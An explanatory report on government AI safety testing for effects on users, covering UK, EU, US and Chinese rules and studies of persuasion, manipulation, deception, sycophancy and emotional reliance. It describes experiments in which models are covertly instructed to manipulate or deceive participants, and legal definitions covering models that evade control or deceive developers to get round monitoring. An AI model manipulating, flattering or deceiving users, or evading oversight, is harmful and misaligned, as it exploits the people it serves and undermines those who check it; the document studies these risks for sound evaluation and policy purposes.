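# Testing AI systems for psychological and social effects in government safety evaluations

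## What does it mean to test an AI system's effects on people?

AI safety evaluation is the practice of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. Governments began to set up their own teams for it in 2023, and those teams have worked mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most advanced level of their time. They usually assess how such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A smaller body of testing covers ordinary use and its effects on users, meaning changes in what people believe, feel or do that result from interacting with an AI system. Examples include a change of mind about a tax proposal and a habit of turning to a chatbot for company every night.

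An uplift test measures how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with other available tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five biology tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped lab and a list of objectives, but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One could search the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

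The second experiment comes from Google DeepMind and is described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In the version on public policy, participants marked their view of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it, for at least five exchanges, with a model secretly instructed to win them over to one side. Others instead turned over cards carrying arguments for one side. Everyone then marked the scale again, and the researchers offered them a petition to sign and the chance to donate part of a cash bonus to a non-profit that, unknown to them, did not exist. The experiment tested whether the conversation changed people's views and whether they would act on them, not how skilled they were.

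Both are randomised trials, experiments that assign people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers both with one definition, which includes effects on behaviour, performance and wellbeing. The participant in the biology trial stands in for an attacker who wants the model's help to harm other people, whereas the participant in the policy trial is the person at risk and may not notice being affected.

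The arithmetic changes too. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express harmful uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A value of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and a value of 5 means that people do five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. This kind of ratio doesn't suit beliefs. Someone has to judge where a person started and ended up before a 20-point shift on an opinion scale can count as an improvement or a loss, since the same shift could lead one user out of a conspiracy theory and another into it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points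 out that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas a "treatment effect" can be positive, negative or zero. Some researchers also use "uplift" for any gain in human performance from AI, while others use it only for help to wrongdoers.

Deciding what to compare the model with is also difficult. For uplift, the natural baseline is a search engine. For effects on users, the choice is less obvious, and it affects the result. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided cards to read, so their design measures what a conversation adds to reading. Comparing the same conversations with a control group that read nothing could well produce a different figure.

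Both kinds of test also use stand-ins for the harm itself. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, and they can't set out to ruin volunteers' finances to see whether a chatbot could do it. They therefore use substitutes such as the invented non-profit, and in both fields they have to infer the danger outside the trial from its results.

### The vocabulary of influence

Human influence is one of six risk domains in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. The institute (AISI) is the British government's research body for the risks of advanced AI, and it tests models before and after release. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), by one of its researchers, defines influence as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have. Testing for influence therefore requires a control group,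 because people's minds and moods also change without AI. The definition covers beneficial influence, such as a chatbot convincing a smoker to quit, as well as harmful influence.

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. If a model sets out the evidence on a congestion charge and the user then comes to support the charge, the model has persuaded by fair means. Akbulut and colleagues call this rational persuasion, in which the person can see the facts and reasons, weigh them, and refuse to be persuaded.

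Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for example through deception, pressure or emotional weakness. Suppose a user tries to cancel a subscription and the chatbot replies that it will be heartbroken and alone. The reply appeals to guilt without giving a reason to keep paying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, instead defines manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. The chatbot's reply might not meet this definition, since a user may understand exactly what it is doing and still give in. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence stops, and legal definitions add further conditions.

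Deception means causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. A customer-service bot deceives when a caller asks whether it is human and it answers yes. Definitions often include the word "deliberately", which is hard to apply to software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this problem by defining the capability to deceive in terms of a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about what the system experiences.

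Relationship-seeking is model behaviour that encourages the user to treat the system as a social partner, such as mirroring the user's emotions or saying it missed them. Emotional reliance is a user's dependence on an AI system for comfort or company to a degree that may harm them. An example would be a widower who stops returning his friends' calls because the chatbot is always available. A tester can identify relationship-seeking from a transcript, but identifying reliance requires following the user over time.

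Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who misreads a conflict with another person and describes it to the model. An overly affirming reply makes the user more certain of a one-sided story. The reply might contain no factual error for a checker to mark.

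In practice these behaviours mix. Gausen notes that a system may lie to win a user over, or use rapport it has already built to make an argument more persuasive. A test that isolates one behaviour is more precise, but somewhat less like what users encounter.

### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Much confusion about test results comes from treating capability, propensity and efficacy as one measurement. Capability is what a model can do when someone instructs or pushes it to. Propensity is how often it shows a behaviour under stated conditions. Efficacy is how much that behaviour changes people's beliefs, feelings or actions.

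The Google DeepMind experiment measures propensity and efficacy separately. One set of instructions gives the model a covert goal and tells it to use manipulative techniques. Another gives it the covert goal without telling it to use those techniques, and forbids it to deceive or invent misinformation. Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity as the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. They measure efficacy by the shift in participants' stated beliefs and their willingness to sign or pay. Because even the milder instructions give the model a hidden agenda, the resulting rate does not apply to ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.

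A model can score high on one measure and low on another for ordinary reasons. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Another model may fill its replies with appeals to guilt and alarm that readers find crude and ignore. A third may use hardly any manipulative cues and still persuade many people because its arguments are good. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "persuasive" efficacy for this last reason, since a changed belief alone does not show whether fair or unfair means produced it.

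Propensity scores also have to be read differently from capability scores. More capability generally means more success, but too little of a propensity can be as bad as too much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. An over-cautious system picks the first, a reckless one picks the third, and only a system within a middle band of risk aversion picks the second. Their mathematical model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success peaks in the middle of the range, whereas in the standard model of capability it rises steadily. Warmth in a chatbot plausibly works the same way, since a distressed user gets little from a cold reply and a very warm one may encourage the dependence that testers worry about. Testers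 therefore can't judge whether a model that is "warmer" than its predecessor is better until someone has decided how much warmth is acceptable.

### The user, the length of use and the setting

A model's answer to a coding problem passes or fails no matter who reads it, but its influence varies with the person and the situation. According to Gausen, influence depends on how susceptible the person is, how long the interaction lasts, and how and where the system is deployed. An argument about interest rates that sways a first-time borrower may not sway an economist. An invitation to talk again tomorrow is a courtesy on the first evening but may be more than that on the sixtieth.

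Economides and colleagues describe the process as a loop. The user interprets a reply in light of their existing beliefs and current mood, weighs it by how fluent and authoritative it seems, and uses it to make a judgement or decision. The outcome then changes how much the user trusts the system next time. If that is right, adding up the effects of single replies won't give the effect of a month's use.

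Most capability tests examine only a model's replies. Vaccaro and colleagues look at the main tools of current safety evaluation, which are fixed question sets, human ratings of model outputs, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. People take part in some of these, but as judges or attackers. A red-teaming exercise ends once the model produces harmful text, so it does not show what a person would do with that text. The AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* is also an output test, although it concerns influence on people. It checks, in five languages and in both text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. It scores the system's answer but does not measure what a misled user would then believe or pay.

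Such tests are cheap and quick enough to run on every new model, and for some behaviour testers need only the output; a bot that denies being a bot has failed whether or not anyone believed it. These tests address what Economides and colleagues call the model-centric question of what a system can do. Trials with people are the most direct way to answer the separate question of how interacting with the system affects the user, though it is disputed whether automated methods can replace them. But each trial tests a particular version of a model on particular people for a particular length of time, so a result from students in one country over a single session is weak evidence about lonely adults elsewhere over a year.

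### What gets tested, when, and at whose demand

A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A product is what a company builds around the model, such as an app with a name, a personality, a memory of past conversations, and perhaps a voice and notifications. The same model can run both a homework tutor and a companion chatbot, which is a product for continuing emotional or social interaction. What the company adds can greatly change how the model affects people. In the Google DeepMind experiment, for example, the two versions of the persuader used the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, with different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything). Testing the model alone can therefore miss effects that the product creates, but the results of a product test may be out of date after the next redesign.

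The available methods also depend on whether the model has been released. Before release there are no ordinary users to observe, so testers examine the model's behaviour or recruit volunteers for an hour or a few weeks. After release, a company can analyse chat logs and anyone can collect reports of harm. This monitoring covers long-term use in real circumstances, which laboratory studies cannot, but it has no control group. If heavy users of a companion chatbot are lonely, the chatbot may have made them so, or lonely people may have sought it out. Outside researchers often cannot study real use at all because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, they have little access to usage records.

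Testing is mandated when a law or binding rule requires it, whether a government, the developer or an outside evaluator carries it out. All other testing is voluntary, including much of what governments do themselves. AISI, for example, describes itself as an independent technical partner to the AI companies, and its studies of persuasion and emotional bonds are voluntary research. In August 2026, the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary government tests that measure the hacking ability of the most advanced American models, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

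Three other public bodies play a large part in the field. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the American government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under European Union rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also writes rules for AI services open to the public.

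## Which tests of frontier models cover effects on users?

The European system is the only one, compared with the British and American systems, that has both a legal duty to test the most advanced models and an official code that lists manipulation as a risk to test for. A British government team studies AI's influence on people, but it cannot compel developers to hand over their models. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary and concentrates on hacking. State laws on frontier models define catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property losses. China's rules on effects on users apply mainly to chatbots that offer human-like company, so they belong with the laws on companion chatbots.

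| System | Is testing binding? | Who tests? | Which risks? | Are effects on users included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | No | The institute, in cooperation with developers | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence | Yes, but apparently as research separate from tests before release |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, though signing the Code is optional | The developer, with some outside evaluation | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Large-scale manipulation is; emotional reliance is not on the list |
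| US: Executive Order 14409 and CAISI | No | Federal agencies | Mainly cyberattacks, with biological and chemical weapons | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large developers must publish and follow a risk framework | The developer | Mass death or injury, or very large property damage | No, apart from some large-scale fraud |

### The United Kingdom

The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, originally planned to examine effects on users as part of its tests before release. An early statement of its methods (AI Safety Institute, 2024) listed four areas for that testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, was to lead the work on societal impacts, which covered both what people use a model for and how interacting with it affects them. The statement also included the ability to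 persuade or deceive humans under autonomous systems, next to a model's ability to copy itself. The institute was therefore concerned about influence both because it might harm the person and because it might help a system escape control.

One of the first societal-impacts tests concerned career advice. The researchers wrote profiles of teenagers and set up a language model as the teenager's "friend", as some apps do. When the prompt included the detail that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time. With less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13 per cent of the time and historian 74 per cent. No teenagers took part, so the test measured the model's outputs and not whether the advice would have changed a decision. The AI Safety Institute planned to go further with user studies of psychological effects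 and effects on people's beliefs.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The career-advice test is a study of bias, so such work no longer fitted the remit. Research on persuasion and emotional bonds continued.

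In its current agenda, the AI Security Institute presents that research largely as a security matter, warning that AI systems could manipulate large groups of people and cause social instability. It also wants to apply its findings to social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into, for example, giving up a password. The institute still plans to study personal welfare, including whether people who take a model's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, and whether long contact with a relationship-seeking model could change people's preferences or behaviour.

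One of the institute's influence studies is a guessing game in which a "detective" chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. A chatbot built to seem as human as possible can take either role. Over repeated rounds with human and AI players, the researchers can measure how well the chatbot reads people's intentions and misleads them, and whether some groups are easier to fool. The study tests the chatbot's ability to deceive when instructed, so it doesn't show how often the same model would deceive a customer who had asked it for help.

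It is harder to tell whether the institute runs any such study before a model's release. The agenda mentions pre-release testing in its sections on cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. For cyber misuse alone, the institute has built more than 80 automated evaluations that it can run quickly on a new model. The section on human influence doesn't mention pre-release testing. It describes laboratory studies with volunteers, surveys of public attitudes, and plans to share the findings with developers and government partners. The published record therefore suggests that this research is separate from pre-release testing, but the institute keeps some of its methods and objectives confidential and may do more than it discloses.

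Speed is probably one reason. An automated hacking test can start as soon as the institute has access to a model, whereas a study with people needs recruitment, ethical review and often several sessions. By the time the results are ready, the developer may have released or replaced the model.

Even a test of influence before release would have limited force in Britain, because the institute is not a regulator. In 2024 it said that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions and did not aim to declare any system safe. It also lacked the capacity to evaluate every new model, so it chose models by estimated risk, using signs such as the computing power used to train them.

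### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act defines systemic risk by the model's reach and its possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition could cover some effects on users, but it doesn't mention manipulation.

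The Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Developers can follow the Code to meet those requirements or demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, must still comply with Article 55 if its model is in the systemic-risk class, but it can make its own case about which risks are systemic and how to test for them.

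Signatories have less freedom because the Code requires them to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

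A model that could run a covert election campaign fits this description well. A chatbot that becomes a lonely user's only confidant by agreeing with everything they say does not, because its behaviour may not be strategic and it harms one person at a time. Signatories must also list other possible risks, so emotional reliance among millions of users might still be included as a risk to public health. But the developer makes that judgement first, about its own product, and has a commercial reason to decide that the risk is small.

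For each risk it identifies, a signatory writes scenarios for how the harm could occur, runs evaluations, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. The evaluations must cover the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and real-world effects, which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and efficacy. The artificialintelligenceact.eu overview presents a range of optional methods, including question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, and a randomised trial is not compulsory. A developer might therefore assess manipulation from transcripts alone, without finding out whether the model changed anyone's mind.

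The AI Office receives two main documents from the developer, a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report. The Framework sets out how the developer will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The developer must finalise it within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before launch. An unredacted copy must reach the AI Office within five business days. The Model Report, submitted before release, covers the risks the developer found in that model, the evaluations, any outside testing and the steps taken to reduce the risks. The public gets high-level summaries of these documents at most, and only when publication is needed to reduce risk, so outsiders can't easily check how, or how seriously, a company tested for manipulation.

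Signatories' duties continue after release, which matters for effects that take months to appear. They must monitor their models in use, for instance by collecting user feedback, and give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions. They must also report serious incidents, within two days where critical infrastructure is affected. The Act counts serious harm to a person's health as a serious incident, which could include a psychiatric crisis. A developer would report such a crisis only if it learned of it and accepted that its model had contributed.

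The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and have a model recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For manipulation, the powers to demand information and access are probably the most useful, because the AI Office can ask for the records behind a company's assessment, or examine the model, before deciding whether the assessment was good enough.

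### What American agencies test now

The American government once planned a programme that came much closer to testing effects on users. In May 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Its three levels were tests of the model, red-teaming, and field tests in which ordinary people would use an AI application under realistic conditions. ARIA got as far as a pilot with three low-stakes tasks on television spoilers, meal planning and travel directions. NIST ran the pilot to develop ways of measuring AI in use. Taking part was voluntary, and the results did not determine whether any model could go on sale.

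When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI has also checked Chinese models for political narratives, but this tests the models' output, not whether readers believe it.

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in early June 2026, is even narrower. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes it as a voluntary arrangement for companies to provide a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds that the government's assessment is classified. The details the administration settled in August concern hacking ability,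 so a model that was very effective at manipulating its users could go through the process without anyone examining that ability.

It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, five Democratic senators describe an episode from the same month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. It had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which, according to the senators, later accounts described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.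 The episode shows that the government can act on a model without a testing law, but it does not set a precedent for doing so over psychological harm.

### How the definition of catastrophe leaves users out

The main state laws on frontier models are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, SB 315, which also requires independent audits. None of the three creates a state testing agency, so the risks a developer must look for depend largely on what "catastrophic risk" means.

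*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds that all three laws use much the same definition, which covers certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage from a single incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a definition very close to California's, and its wording leaves little room for effects on users.

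A harm has to meet two conditions. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss or damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
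- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot encouraged the delusions of 60 users over several months and all of them ended up in hospital, it would be hard to describe their separate conversations as a single incident. Encouraging a delusion is not on the list of acts, and it is unclear from the definitions whether a psychiatric illness is a "serious injury". A shift in political opinion is even further from being covered, since it involves no injury or lost property.

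A model that ran a fraud on its own and took more than $1 billion from its victims could meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, because the bill counts theft by false pretence as theft, but the whole fraud would have to count as one incident. Developers must also report deception as a critical safety incident, but only if the model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get round its monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They therefore don't have to report a model under this rule for deceiving a user about its feelings for them.

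The same definition would affect outside assessors, who would have to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The comfort a chatbot gives lonely people could presumably count as a benefit, but any dependence it causes would not count as a catastrophic risk. An assessor could therefore follow the bill and still approve a model whose effects on users were bad overall.

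### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would require testing that is now voluntary. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Who would test or assess? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Department of Energy | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
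| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Private assessors with a federal licence | Discussion draft from June 2026; the FRONTIER Act followed it |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Franklin and Trahan) | Private assessors with a federal licence | Introduced in July 2026; Trahan has since revised it |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | National Security Agency | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 |
| Duty-of-care bill (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | In dispute | Talks at a standstill on 29 September 2026 |
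| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft of 2 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Introduced in the Senate |

The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the widest list of risks among those with a published text. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), as AGORA reproduces it, would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators. They also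 include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, but the bill does not name psychological harm.

An official determined to test for effects on users could perhaps do so under the bill, because its definition of loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its designers' instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that encourages dependence after its developer instructed it not to. But the bill's testing methods suggest a different focus. It calls for classified tests and for red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and it does not mention studies with ordinary users. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

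The Great American AI Act came closer to covering harm spread across many users. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Serious injuries in unrelated conversations might therefore have added up to a catastrophe. But a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the two sponsors, lists the risks for assessors as cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with weapons and loss of control. Seven weeks later the FRONTIER Act, reported as H.R. 9925 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), included the single-incident requirement.

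Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act leaves more room for testing effects on users. It would cover models that perform well, or could after modification, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. A board based at NIST would choose the technical evaluations for applying that standard, and it could in principle decide that mass manipulation or emotional reliance endangers public health. The National Security Agency would run the tests, but as an intelligence service it is unlikely to study effects such as loneliness. According to King & Spalding, developers would have to give the agency access at least 21 days before release but would not need its approval, and the agency's findings would only inform voluntary fixes.

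A testing window of three weeks, or the 30 days in the executive order, might be long enough for a persuasion experiment in which each participant has one conversation, but it is too short to observe whether people come to depend on a chatbot over several months. A law that required evidence on reliance before release would need to allow a longer window or permit results from an earlier version of the model.

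Warner's July package also contains a bill that would have models tested for harm to individuals. As *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, explains, his Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act would set up a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models. Its targets are AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The victims are the people in the images, who may never have used the system, so this is not a test of effects on users. It does show that at least one senator considers model testing suitable for personal harms as well as for national security. (Warner shortens the bill's name to SAFE AI Act, but it is unrelated to the House bill with the same short name.)

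The Senate negotiations between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar started from a narrower concern. Their draft would give AI developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Under one option, the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

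Two newer proposals would give the government more power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. They consider the House SAFE AI Act stronger still. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use, and require models to meet government safety standards. Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to 2 December. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

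Those standards could largely determine whether the SAFE AI Act would protect users from manipulation or dependence. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs refers to threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. "Public safety" is broad enough to allow a standard on manipulation, but CAISI's current priorities are cyberattacks and weapons, so evaluators would probably begin with those.

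### A separate track for chatbots

Members of Congress have paid attention to how chatbots affect people. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major federal proposals on chatbots, separate from the frontier bills. Politicians and campaigners tend to treat chatbots' effects on people and frontier AI as separate issues. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess because, Stan reports, he wanted to concentrate on child safety bills.

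A letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups makes the same division. The signatories ask for binding safety standards and independent evaluation of advanced models as the minimum for any federal law. They list further safety requirements for children's chatbots among several other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The coalition probably set these priorities because it wanted a short list that all its members could support. A lack of interest in young users can't explain them, because one signatory, Common Sense Media, campaigns on children's use of technology.

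This division could have legal consequences because some of the federal drafts would override state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that laws protecting minors, and rules on how companies deploy and use AI, would survive. Under that version, states could therefore have kept regulating companion chatbots while losing much of their authority over frontier models.

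The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of an AI model, while leaving them free to regulate its use after release. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a law that required changes to a model's training or testing before release would be harder to classify. It was therefore unclear whether a state could have required developers to test for emotional reliance before launch. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the newest drafts (the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act) would override stronger state laws.

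## What must makers of companion chatbots test for?

Laws on companion chatbots apply to the finished product, while frontier-model rules apply to the underlying model. Some companion chatbot laws deal directly with emotional reliance, but they rarely require companies to test for it. China requires a safety assessment that covers how a service handles users in crisis and how long people use it. California and New York require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. None of the three requires companies to measure whether their chatbots leave people lonelier or more dependent. If a company offers its chatbot as a treatment, American law classes it as a medical device and requires evidence about users' health.

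### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic (human-like) AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. The rules are binding and took effect on 15 July. One reason for them was concern about young people's use of chatbots. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI.

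The Measures cover services that provide the public in China with continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research as exclusions. These services are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so a homework tutor that provides it is not exempt.

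Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat "continuing" as the key word in *Regulatory Themes and Compliance Boundaries of Human-Like AI Interaction*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. The rules cover long-term companionship but not a single exchange with a customer-service bot. These examples don't help much with an assistant that someone uses for both work and comfort.

A more precise test was under discussion while the Measures were still a draft. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Under his proposal, a conversation counts as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria:

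- The system has an active ability to recognise emotions.
- What it recognises affects its replies.
- It shows a "structured empathetic style".

An ordinary assistant that detects sadness and softens its answer would qualify under this test, whatever purpose its maker sells it for. The committee had asked for submissions towards a technical standard, but the Measures themselves contain no such test.

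Some of the bans match the terms researchers use. The Measures, as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa Partners (2026), forbid providers from catering to users so excessively that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. This makes one form of sycophancy unlawful. The Measures also forbid providers from psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, and from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. These rules protect adults as well as children. Providers must also remind every user about the time after every two hours of continuous use.

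### What the Chinese assessment examines

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office in any of these cases:

- It launches a human-like service or adds such functions to an existing one.
- New technology changes the service substantially.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or at least 100,000 monthly active users.
- There is a safety risk that could affect national security or the public interest.
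- The authorities specify another circumstance or tell the provider to do an assessment.

Any one of these conditions is enough to require an assessment, so a new companion app needs one however few users it has. The user thresholds matter mainly for services that were already running or have grown since launch.

The assessment must give priority to eight subjects: the provider's safeguards, its handling of training data, how it recognises and responds to users in extreme distress, user numbers with ages and time spent, protections for minors and older people, complaints, the correction of serious risks found earlier, and anything else that needs particular attention. The Measures set no test method or pass mark. A company could probably complete most of the report from its server logs, its complaint records and a description of its safeguards, without asking any users about their wellbeing.

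Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. The assessment covers it only indirectly, through time spent and the general review of safeguards. Time is a poor measure of dependence, because someone who chats for twenty minutes a day and has nobody else to talk to may be more dependent than someone who chats for three hours on a Sunday and has plenty of friends. The ban on excessive catering depends on what happens to users' relationships, but the assessment doesn't require anyone to collect evidence about that.

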